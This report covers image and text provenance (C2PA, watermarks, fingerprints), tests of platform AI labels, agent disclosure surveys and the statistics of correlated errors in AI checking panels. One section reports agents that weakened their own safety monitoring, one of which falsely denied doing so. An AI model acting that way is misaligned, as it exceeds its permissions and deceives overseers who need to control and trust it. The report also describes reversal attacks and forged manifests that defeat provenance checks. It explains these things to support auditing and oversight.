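The other backup is a fingerprint, also called a soft hash. Unlike an ordinary hash, it is designed to stay the same when a picture changes slightly. A service computes the fingerprint from the picture's broad features and stores it in a database. When a copy turns up, the service computes the copy's fingerprint and looks for a match. This method doesn't alter the picture, but it works only for pictures that someone has registered. Two different pictures can also have the same fingerprint, so a person may need to check the match.

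| Method | Screenshot | Compression | Cropping | Deliberate removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Lost | Lost or no longer matches, unless the software signs a new one | Lost or no longer matches, unless the software signs a new one | Easy |
| Invisible watermark | Usually survives | Usually survives | Survives small crops | Possible with skill |
| Fingerprint | Usually still matches | Usually still matches | May match after small crops | Possible by altering the picture to avoid a match |

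### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Since each method fails differently, combining them seems sensible. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worked out what a combination could establish under favourable conditions. They assumed that a secure online service creates the picture, signs it, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint. The service also keeps a copy of the manifest, which can be found through either the watermark or the fingerprint.

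The study then lists the results that a validator might get after attacks and errors. The manifest check has three possible results: the manifest is present and its hash matches the file, the manifest is present but its hash doesn't match, or the manifest is missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks have five possible results each. For example, the detector might find a watermark that leads to a matching manifest, one that leads to a manifest missing from the store, or no watermark at all. Together these give 75 combinations, of which the study lists 60 as possible.

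Only 20 of the 60 combinations gave high confidence, and in all 20 the file's hash exactly matched the hash in a signed manifest. In 16 of them, that manifest was still attached to the file. In the other four, the attached manifest was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored manifest that matched. Of the remaining 40 combinations, the study rated ten "low" and 18 "lowest", and it concluded that the validator could not assert any provenance in the other 12.

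The 20 in 60 figure is not a success rate, because the combinations are not equally likely and the study didn't measure files in circulation. Young and colleagues expect that most files will yield no usable result for now.

The watermark raises confidence only if someone removed the manifest but left the data covered by the hash intact. A screenshot of the charity's picture has a different hash, so the result is still low confidence even if the watermark survives and leads to the right manifest.

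This result partly follows from the definition, because a watermark or fingerprint alone can't provide high confidence if that requires an exact match. Microsoft also co-founded C2PA. But the definition is reasonable, because a watermark is useful only if it survives edits, so finding one can't show that the picture is unedited.

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, because they worry that people will trust weak signals too much and that attackers will exploit this. Investigators could still have access to the weaker signals, and a public tool that did show them would need to distinguish them clearly from the strong ones.

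This would prevent some false alarms, but a reader who checked the screenshot of the flooded high street would learn nothing, even though a detector could tell that the picture probably came from an AI tool. The people best able to examine doubtful pictures would be those companies had chosen to trust. A public message such as "AI watermark found, file altered since signing" would be more useful to that reader, provided people understood it.

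### How an accurate record can discredit a real photograph

The main reason for caution is what Young and colleagues call a reversal attack, which makes real pictures look synthetic or synthetic pictures look real. For example, if a resident photographs a flood barrier that failed to close, someone who wants to protect the agency responsible could make the photograph look synthetic.

1. The attacker opens the genuine photograph in an AI editor and removes a crisp packet from the pavement.
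2. The editor signs a manifest recording, accurately, that AI modified the picture. It also adds its usual AI watermark.
3. The attacker posts the edited copy widely.
4. Viewers run it through a simple checking tool, which detects the watermark and displays "AI-generated or modified".

Many viewers will conclude that the broken barrier is fake. The attacker didn't forge a signature or break any code, and the label is accurate.

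The study's main defence is to show viewers more detail. If the tool displays the original picture and outlines the edited area, they can see that AI changed a patch of pavement and left the barrier alone. C2PA provides a field for this area and recommends using it, but software that can't record the area precisely may leave it out. The defence also depends on the platform preserving the manifest. Signing the original at the start would protect the resident better, since anyone could then compare the two versions.

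Attackers can also attach a misleading record to an AI image. Nemecek and colleagues signed each of their 500 watermarked AI images with a manifest that recorded only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the field that would have disclosed the AI origin. All 500 manifests were cryptographically valid. Content Credentials Verify, a public validator, displayed the one image they submitted as human-edited. Its only warning was that the certificate came from an unrecognised issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves.

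C2PA requires a source type when software creates new content. But software that opens an existing file may have no way to determine where the file came from, and the user may prefer not to say.

Nemecek and colleagues also tested a simple remedy that checks the manifest and the watermark together and flags any picture whose watermark indicates AI but whose manifest doesn't. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including the 2,000 with contradictory records. Companies could build such a check from tools they already have. But it would fail if an attacker removed the watermark first, because nothing would then contradict the false manifest.

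### Signing on personal devices

The favourable conditions in the Microsoft study include signing on a secure server. Cameras, phones and laptops often have to sign offline, and their owners may be the attackers.

A laptop's owner can usually change any program on it, including the one that builds manifests. Special hardware can stop the secret key from leaving the laptop, but it is much harder to stop an altered program on the laptop from using the key. Young and colleagues conclude that a valid manifest from a laptop shows that the file hasn't changed since signing, but that the manifest's statements may be inaccurate. Phones are safer because they can detect whether someone has unlocked the operating system and report whether the signing program is running unmodified.

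*Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes that cameras sign pictures inside a protected part of their hardware and add proof that certified software did the signing. That would make forgeries like the Nikon one harder, but it wouldn't stop someone from photographing an AI image on a screen.

From version 2.3, C2PA certificates can reflect how secure the signing device is. Young and colleagues note that validators lack guidance on how to show this to the public. If platforms hide records from less secure devices, they will hide some of the most important ones, such as a witness's video of police violence during an internet shutdown.

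### Naming signers and protecting them

That witness may also have good reason to stay anonymous. A name makes a record more useful because viewers can judge the source and ask questions, but the police can also use it to identify the witness.

C2PA handles this mainly by making names optional. The ordinary signature belongs to the maker of the camera or software, and people can add their own names in a separate identity assertion. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025) discusses how the coalition has moved identity outside its core specification. C2PA acknowledges that how reliable a name is now depends on which identity scheme the signer chose.

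Leaving out the creator's name doesn't guarantee anonymity. In C2PA's example of a photograph, the manifest includes the camera's details, the location and a thumbnail. For AI images, the prompt can also contain personal information. The specification therefore encourages software makers to let creators control what goes in. An assertion can also be removed later as long as the new claim records the removal, so viewers know that something is missing but not what it was.

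Some privacy measures have created security holes. C2PA lets devices leave location data outside the hash so that people can delete it later, but this also allowed the researchers to insert a false location on the Pixel. Golaszewski and colleagues propose additional signatures as a safer way to allow such deletions. Wersényi and Koech (2026), in *Content Credentials*, propose encrypted metadata. The witness's location could then stay in the file, but only those with the key, such as a court, could read it. Someone would still have to decide who gets the key, and a government might demand it.

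Privacy is also why checking for revoked certificates is optional. The only method C2PA permits is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which reveals to the service that somebody is looking at a file from that signer. A validator could instead download a list of all revoked certificates and look up the signer privately. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that this protects privacy better, but C2PA forbids it. Permitting such lists could improve both security and privacy.

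### Text and decisions

Public bodies mostly use AI to produce text, such as letters, summaries and recommendations. C2PA can cover text in files that hold metadata, such as PDFs and Office documents. The welfare office in the housing benefit case could therefore issue its refusal as a signed PDF. The manifest could use the fields that C2PA describes to record the model version, the paragraphs the model wrote, the prompt and the settings. It could also include a hash of the tax authority's reply.

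That would help the woman who received the refusal, because the office couldn't later substitute a different model version or income figure without invalidating the signature. But if an official pastes the text into an email or prints the letter, that copy won't include the manifest.

Watermarks are weaker for text than for images. A common method makes the model slightly favour certain words according to a secret rule, and a detector then counts how often they appear. At least one large developer has adopted a text watermark. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) cites an August 2026 page from Anthropic on how the watermark in its Claude models works. Young and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can defeat text watermarks and that detectors perform worse on short passages. A one-word decision such as "refused" is too short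 to carry this kind of watermark.

For decisions, signing a stored record therefore makes more sense than marking the words. The office could sign a record of the input, the model version and the output, and give the applicant a copy. It wouldn't matter if someone retyped the letter, because the record would exist separately.

The office could still record an approved model version while running a cheaper one. An auditor with access to the approved version could run it on the recorded input and settings, then compare the result with the recorded output. The two might differ even if the record is accurate, because the same model can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, so the auditor would need to repeat the test on many decisions before accusing anyone.

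## What field tests of labels and disclosures have found

A picture can keep its manifest or watermark and still reach viewers with no sign that AI made it, because the platform decides whether to look for the mark and what to display. Since 2025, journalists and researchers have tested platforms by posting AI images and videos and checking for labels.

### Posting AI images to see who labels them

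For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. They confirmed that the file had a C2PA manifest disclosing the use of AI, then posted it on eight platforms with default settings. Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a notice that called the clip "altered or synthetic content." The notice was in the video's description, which viewers see only if they click through. All eight platforms removed the manifest, so viewers couldn't have checked the file for it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

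A test of one video can't show how often labelling fails. Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, published a larger test in the same month, October 2025. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (about 33%). Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

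Some of these failures happened after the platform had received the information. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. In those cases the record reaches the platform intact, but viewers can't access it to learn that a picture came from an AI tool.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and Google was adding C2PA data more consistently. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of the content from OpenAI's tools.

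### Why a mark that was present went unseen

IPTC (2026), the standards body for news metadata, traced the pattern in the March failures to how each generator marked its files. All three companies used the standard code for AI-made pictures from IPTC's vocabulary, but they didn't all put it in the same place. Meta wrote it in the Digital Source Type field of the ordinary photo metadata. OpenAI and Google put it in a C2PA manifest, but used different versions of the C2PA specification.

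A platform therefore had to look in the right place and understand the right version. Three of the five illustrate the problem:

| Platform | Meta's mark (photo metadata) | OpenAI's mark (simpler C2PA manifest) | Google's mark (more complex C2PA manifest) | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Missed | Read | Read | 67% |
| Pinterest | Read | Read | Missed | 67% |
| Instagram | Read on some images | Missed | Missed | 14% |

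LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise images from Meta's tool that Instagram recognised. The files still had their original marks intact, in a published format, but the three platforms' software did not check where those marks were stored.

This also explains the two identical scores. If a third of the test files came from each generator, a platform that missed every file from one generator and read every file from the other two would score 67%. LinkedIn would then have scored 100% in a test without Meta's images and 0% in a test with only Meta's images. Because the percentages depend heavily on which generators the tester picks, they are a poor guide to how much AI content goes unlabelled on a platform overall, but better evidence of which connections between generators and platforms work.

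IPTC recommends that generators write the code in both places. Platforms could also read both, which at the time only Pinterest seemed to do. Either change looks easier than making a watermark that survives an attack. The case weakens the assumption that adopting a standard makes systems interoperable, because Google and Pinterest both used C2PA and Google's disclosure still didn't get through. Requiring every generator and platform to handle a shared set of test files correctly before advertising support would have exposed the mismatch. Auditors who want to join the logs of several AI agents could have the same problem if one supplier stores the trace code in a place that another supplier's software doesn't read.

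### What the posting tests leave out

These tests were fairly easy for the platforms because most of the companies whose tools the testers used had promised to mark their output, and the testers weren't trying hard to hide anything. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that even saving an AI video on a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the metadata that many platforms rely on. Cropping also defeated the labels.

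Another approach is to examine the content people come across. The non-profit AI Forensics examined search results on TikTok and Instagram and found labels on about half of the TikTok posts with AI imagery. On Instagram the figure was 23%, but there were only 13 such posts, so one more label would have raised it by almost eight percentage points. Many of the TikTok disclosures came from users and sat in long lists of hashtags, where viewers could easily miss them, so the share of labelled posts overstates how many viewers knew they were seeing AI imagery.

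All of these figures also reflect only the time of testing. Between October 2025 and March 2026, four of the five platforms that Indicator tested raised the share of AI content they labelled correctly.

### Detectors that the public can use

A viewer who finds no label can try a detector. Some detect a particular company's mark, and since August 2026 laws in California and the European Union have required many AI companies to offer this kind of detector. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS checked thirteen companies that met California's threshold of a million monthly users. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and smaller firms that generate images, voices or music.

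Seven of the thirteen appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The testers ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognised every image from its own tool. Recognising these images should be easy, since a company knows exactly what mark it puts in its files.

Indicator published these results on 12 August, ten days after the legal duties began, so some companies may have been late to comply. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, lists Meta and TikTok among the companies that introduced detectors in recent months, so the count of six could soon be out of date.

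Even with more detectors, someone who sees the picture of the flooded high street wouldn't know which tool made it and might have to try one company's detector after another. If none found anything, the picture could be a photograph, or it could come from a company that has no detector or whose detector missed it. General detectors, which look for statistical traces of AI instead of a company's mark, avoid this search but also make mistakes. In The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), Mike Perkins, who has studied such tools at British University Vietnam, doubts that any will ever be fully reliable and expects them to struggle as generators improve.

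### Whether labels help people judge what is true

Even labels that worked perfectly would show viewers only how a picture was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. A false story about a flood this week can use a real photograph of an older flood, and an AI image can illustrate a true story.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, ran an experiment on that difference. They showed 1,354 people in the US and the EU the same 24 simulated social media posts, six for each combination of human-made or AI image and true or false claim. One group saw no labels. A second saw a correct label on every AI image. For the last group, one in three posts was mislabelled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made images had one. Participants decided whether each claim was true.

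| Image | Claim | Effect of labels on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI | False | More correct: 84.9% with a label, 82.1% without |
| AI | True | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | False | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | True | No clear difference |

People seem to have taken a label on an image as a sign that the claim was false, and the absence of a label as a sign that it was true. This shortcut works for false claims with AI images, the case legislators mostly have in mind, but the gain there was under three percentage points. It misleads people in the cases shown in the table's two middle rows.

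To see whether the gains outweighed the losses, Höltervennhoff and colleagues calculated sensitivity, which measures how well people tell true claims from false ones, regardless of how readily they believe claims in general. The formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often scores zero. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Someone with no leaning toward either answer would judge about 59% of posts correctly at the first score and 58% at the second. The drop only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels do harm overall, but the result does not support the hope that they make people better judges of the news. About 76% of participants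 who saw labels still wanted them on real platforms.

The effect of labels on unlabelled pictures matters most when labelling is incomplete. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) measured this effect with 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person saw twelve posts, half of them with AI images, and judged whether the events shown had really happened. In the groups that saw labels, only three of the six AI images were labelled. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased that of unlabelled images by roughly 0.05, about a fifth as much.

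Even an effect that small could matter, because there may be many more unlabelled images than labelled ones. At those rates, five unlabelled AI images would together gain about as much credibility as one labelled image loses, and in March 2026 Instagram left six AI images unlabelled for each one it labelled. This comparison is rough, because people probably infer less from a missing label when labels are rare. Still, it suggests that a platform can't assume that labelling a few AI images is better than labelling none.

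Detailed provenance records might do better than a two-word label. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the US and UK a mock social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. Seeing a picture's history often helped people doubt deceptive media, especially composites made from several sources. However, it also made some people's judgments of honest media less accurate. When the record was incomplete or invalid, people trusted the picture less, even if it was honest, because they confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. Provenance records break easily in ordinary use, so this confusion could hurt many honest photographers.

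The largest of these experiments looks more encouraging for provenance. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed news previews to 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Adding C2PA information to the photographs made people rate them as more transparent and credible and trust the news outlet more. But the experiment included no AI images, so it couldn't show whether the labels helped anyone tell real pictures from fake ones. The researchers also had to fill in some missing details and used standard placeholder text for the editing history. Participants had no way to check any of this information, and more trust is a good result only if the information deserves it.

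### What developers of AI agents disclose

There seems to be no equivalent of the posting tests of picture labels for agents, which act as well as produce content. The closest thing is a survey of what developers make public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 45 items of information on each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025.

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety and evaluation, giving 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, a document in which the developer describes a system's risks and the tests for them. Cards for the underlying model are more common, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools,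 memory and permissions.

More of the 30 agents supported a common protocol than showed users in detail what they did. Twenty supported MCP and six supported A2A, while ten gave users a detailed trace of their actions and another six gave only a summary of their reasoning. ChatGPT Agent was the only one that signed its web requests, and six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

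Disclosure was worst among the agents that a welfare office or licensing department would be most likely to buy. Enterprise products, which businesses configure for their own workflows, had no public information for 66% of their safety entries, compared with 44% for chat products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* links these gaps to the way companies divide the work. One firm supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, and no single organisation is clearly responsible for evaluating the result.

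An empty entry means only that the researchers found no public information. A developer may have run tests and kept the results private, or shared them with customers under contract. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The researchers didn't test the agents, so the filled entries mostly repeat what developers chose to publish. The survey can therefore show where outsiders lack information but not whether the available information is right, which is a serious limit for auditability.

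### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents that bear on whether records about agents can be trusted. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that agents running on the company's models weakened internal safety monitoring while doing other work. In both cases, the agent had treated routine coding instructions as permission. One agent then falsely told the user that it had not weakened the monitoring.

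OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agent pursued its task too doggedly, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The motive matters a great deal for predicting what such agents will do next, but it matters less to an auditor, because the monitoring was weaker whether the agent damaged it by accident or to avoid detection.

Hash chains and signatures don't close that gap, because they can't protect an entry or alert that the agent stopped the system from creating. The denial also shows why an auditor can't settle the question by asking the agent. Whoever runs the agent needs to keep the monitoring on a system that the agent has no permission to change, and to treat it as an alarm if that system unexpectedly stops reporting. The gateway log in the licence case would meet the first requirement if the contractor's agent couldn't alter the gateway.

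That protects the record from the agent, but not from the company that runs both. The public knows about these two incidents because OpenAI chose to publish them, and a company could probably have kept them quiet. An outside auditor would need a copy of the monitoring data, or at least a regular signal that monitoring was still running, sent directly to a system the company didn't control.

Two incidents can't show how often agents interfere with their own monitoring. The account doesn't include the number of comparable tasks in which agents left the monitoring alone, and any count would miss incidents that nobody noticed. But even one case shows that an operator can't assume an agent will leave its monitoring intact.

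### From labels to public decisions

None of these audits, surveys and experiments traced how a record was used in a public decision. The posting tests checked only whether a label appeared, and the experiments recorded only participants' answers to questions about posts. These results would be weak evidence about a case like that of the claimant who lost a housing benefit because of late wages.

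One experiment comes slightly closer because it used text. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw a label saying that AI had written an article. The label made the text seem less accurate but had few wider effects. If official letters worked the same way, a notice that AI had drafted a refusal might make recipients more suspicious of all refusals, whether correct or not. The notice wouldn't help the claimant find the €2,700 that the agent had misread.

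In a more useful test, a welfare office could give a randomly chosen half of refused applicants the income figures and rules behind the decision, and give the other half the usual letter. Researchers would then compare how many people in each group appealed, how many appeals succeeded, and how long the corrections took. To learn whether the records gave anyone control beyond a single case, they would also have to check whether the office changed the agent after the first successful appeals or kept making the same mistake with new applicants.

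## Why agreement can mislead: the probability theory

A welfare office could try to catch mistakes in its refusal letters by asking several AI models to check each draft and sending only the drafts that most of the models approve. The usual argument for such panels goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose three judges decide independently whether a claim is true, and each is right 90% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 24.3%, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, which gives it an error rate of 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single judge.

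Condorcet's theorem extends this to panels of any odd size. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100%. Even if each judge is right only 60% of the time, a panel of 101 independent judges would reach the right answer about 98% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the theorem's two conditions. Competence means that all judges have the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. Independence means that knowing whether one judge was right doesn't help you predict whether another was. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) adds that the question must have exactly two possible answers, which fits a choice between approving and rejecting a draft.

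If the judges are each right less than half the time, the theorem's result reverses, and adding judges makes the majority less accurate. Three independent judges who are each right 30% of the time reach a correct majority only 21.6% of the time. This can happen even when average accuracy is high. A model that handles 90% of all benefit claims correctly might handle only 30% of those with late wages correctly. Adding more such models would make a wrongful refusal more likely for the woman whose employer paid three months' wages at once.

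Independence requires more than a lack of contact. People who vote by secret ballot can't influence each other's votes, but if they have all heard the same lying witness, they will tend to make the same mistake. Similarly, models from rival companies may never exchange information and still make the same mistakes because they share a source of error.

Considering each type of case separately may restore independence, but it can violate the competence condition. Whatever misleads the models is present in every late-wage claim, so any remaining differences between them may well be independent. But on those claims, the models are right at most half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this a fundamental tension between the two conditions and offers a more realistic theorem. Under its weaker assumptions, larger panels still do better, but their accuracy levels off at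 roughly the share of cases in which the available facts point to the right answer.

### How often two models accept the same false claim

The simplest form of cross-verification uses two models. The dangerous outcome is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim and nobody gets a warning. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that how often false agreement occurs depends on only three numbers.

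For each false claim, E1 is 1 if the first model accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it, and E2 is the corresponding value for the second model. The average of E1 over all false claims is p1, the rate at which the first model accepts them, and the average of E2 is p2, the second model's rate. The product E1·E2 is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate, FA.

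The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p1·p2. The error correlation, ρ, is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives:

FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims get past both. If ρ is 0.4, that share rises to 1% + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.6%. A moderate correlation more than quadruples the rate of undetected errors, even though neither model has become less accurate.

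FA can never exceed the smaller of p1 and p2, because the two models can't both accept more false claims than either accepts alone. Gorbett and colleagues give the example of models with error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent errors would produce false agreement on 0.5% of false claims, but the rate could be as high as 5%. Someone who knows only the two error rates could therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

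The most different checker isn't always the best one. Suppose the office replaces its second model with one whose errors are half as correlated with the first model's (ρ = 0.2), but which accepts 20% of false claims instead of 10%. By the same formula, false agreement becomes 2% + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4, or 4.4%. The office gains almost nothing, because the new model's extra errors offset the benefit of the lower correlation.

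### What two approvals are worth

An official who sees that both models have approved a draft wants to know how likely it is that the draft is wrong anyway. That also depends on how many drafts are wrong to begin with. Bayes' rule combines the two. If f is the share of all claims that are false, and TA is the share of true claims that both models accept, then:

false share of jointly accepted claims = f·FA / (f·FA + (1−f)·TA)

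In this example, two models check the same 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false. Both models accept the same 720 of the 800 true claims (90%), and each accepts 20 of the 200 false ones (10%). The table shows the results at three levels of error correlation.

| Error correlation on false claims | False claims both accept | False share of jointly accepted claims | First model's false acceptances that the second rejects |
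|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.3% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 9.2 | 1.3% | 54% |
| 1 | 20 | 2.7% | 0% |

The bottom row also shows the result of using the first model alone. Adding a second model with independent errors would cut the false share from 2.7% to 0.3%, but if the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.4, it would fall only to 1.3%. That would still be good enough in some settings. But an office that assumed independence would expect about 280 mistakes in 100,000 joint approvals when there were about 1,260.

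The share of claims that are false matters just as much. Suppose the same two models have a correlation of 0.4. If 5% of all claims are false, about 0.3% of the claims that both models accept are false. If half of all claims are false, that figure rises to about 4.9%. So a pair of models that performs well on routine letters may be much less reliable on a batch of disputed cases, even if the models behave no differently.

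### How many votes a panel contains

If two models share errors, one response is to add more models. The effective number of votes measures how much this helps. It is the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a panel of k models with correlated errors.

The derivation starts with the average of the panel's votes. If each vote has variance σ² and the votes are independent, the average has variance σ²/k, so it settles down as the panel grows. If every pair has correlation ρ, each pair also adds a covariance of ρσ², and the variance of the average becomes σ²(1+(k−1)ρ)/k. Setting this equal to the variance for n independent judges, σ²/n, gives:

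n = k / (1+(k−1)ρ)

| Models in the panel | Effective votes at ρ = 0.1 | Effective votes at ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 |

As k grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the example of a committee of a thousand with a correlation of 0.1, which is worth about ten independent voters. At a correlation of 0.4, no number of models is worth more than two and a half independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to a real panel and found that its nine judges amounted to two effective votes.

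The basic idea predates language models. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) proved similar limits for sources whose estimates have related errors, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

The formula assumes that all pairs of models have roughly the same correlation, so it can mislead for a panel of eight near-copies and one very different model. It also describes how much the share of votes varies, not how often the majority is right.

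The three judges from Condorcet's example illustrate the second limitation. Suppose each is still right 90% of the time, but every pair has an error correlation of 0.4. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, analyses a model in which the chance of a correct answer varies from question to question but is the same for every judge. It proves that, in this model, the majority's accuracy falls steadily as the correlation rises, until it equals that of a single judge. For the three judges, the majority would be right about 91.9% of the time, compared with 97.2% if their errors were independent and 90% for a single judge.

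But with the same individual accuracies and pairwise correlations, the majority could be right anywhere from 86.2% to 95.4% of the time, and the low end is worse than asking one judge. The rate depends on whether shared errors tend to involve two judges at a time or all three, which we can't tell from pairwise figures.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) proposes measuring the co-failure rate, β, which is the share of questions that every model in a group gets wrong. A method that has to pick one of the models' answers, such as voting, will get all of these questions wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1−β even if it picks correctly on every other question.

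The ceiling applies to majority votes, weighted votes, and "routers" (programs that choose which model answers each question). It doesn't apply to a method that writes a new answer, or to a person who checks the answers against ground truth.

These failures are easier to notice when the question is open, because models that are all wrong may give different answers, which alerts the reader to a problem. When the only options are approve and reject, models that are all wrong must give the same answer, so the reader gets no such warning.

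Chen shows that β for three or more models cannot be calculated from pairwise correlations, which people report more often. The following version of Chen's proof uses two groups of three models, A, B and C, and four equally common types of question.

| Type of question | Who is wrong in the first group | Who is wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | Only A |
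| 3 | A and C | Only B |
| 4 | B and C | Only C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two of the four types, or half the time. Any two models are both wrong on one type, or 25% of the time. Independent errors would give the same rate (0.5 × 0.5), so every pairwise correlation is zero. An auditor who compared the models two at a time couldn't distinguish the groups, even though β is 0% in the first and 25% in the second.

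The example also shows that a low β doesn't guarantee an accurate majority vote. In the first group, some model always has the right answer, but the majority is wrong on three of the four types. The second group has a lower ceiling on its accuracy, yet its majority is right 75% of the time. β limits how accurate a panel could be if it always picked a right answer when one of its models gave one, so an office that counts votes also needs to measure how often the majority is right.

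β matters more in large panels because chance errors cancel out but errors shared by every model don't. Suppose 4.3% of questions mislead every model, perhaps because a widely copied source is wrong, and each model independently gets 6% of the remaining questions wrong. Each model is then wrong about 10% of the time, and each pair has an error correlation of about 0.4. The majority will still be wrong on that 4.3% of questions however many such models the office adds. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove that there is a similar lower limit on the majority's error rate when the shared influence varies gradually instead of misleading every model at once.

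Chen also proves that a common statistical shortcut gets worse as the panel grows. The shortcut fits a smooth bell-curve model to the pairwise correlations and uses it to predict β. It is exact for two models, but as the panel grows, its prediction shrinks toward zero, while the real rate stays at or above the share of questions that mislead every model. The only safe method is to grade the models on questions with known answers and count the ones that all of them miss. Even then, an auditor who finds none among 100 questions can't rule out a β of nearly 3%.

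### Where shared errors come from

Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web text. If many websites repeat a wrong explanation of a benefit rule, several models may learn it, even if their developers never cooperated. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked models from four companies about the features of 300 writing systems and found that their answers departed from the expected ones in nearly the same directions. The study attributes this to the web text the models share. That is plausible, but the companies may also use similar training methods, and the study's design can't separate the two effects.

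Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation. This is cheaper than collecting new material but can pass on mistakes along with skills. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found signs of heavy distillation in most of the models it tested, with Claude, Doubao and Gemini among the exceptions. A checker from a different company may therefore be partly a copy of the model it checks, and outsiders often have no way to find out.

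After initial training, developers adjust models using human ratings and other feedback, a stage called post-training. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reviews the research on why models produce such uniform text and concludes that studies have most consistently identified post-training as the main cause. In the distillation study, however, models showed fewer signs of copying after post-training than before it. The two results may be compatible, since the first concerns how varied a model's outputs are and the second how closely they resemble another model's. Neither directly measures shared errors. Models can write in a similar style without making the same mistakes, and uniform answers do no harm when they are correct.

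*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same basic architecture or a similar size. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found shared errors in forecasts by models from three companies. It suggests overlapping data, similar feedback training and similar architecture as possible causes, but didn't test which of them mattered.

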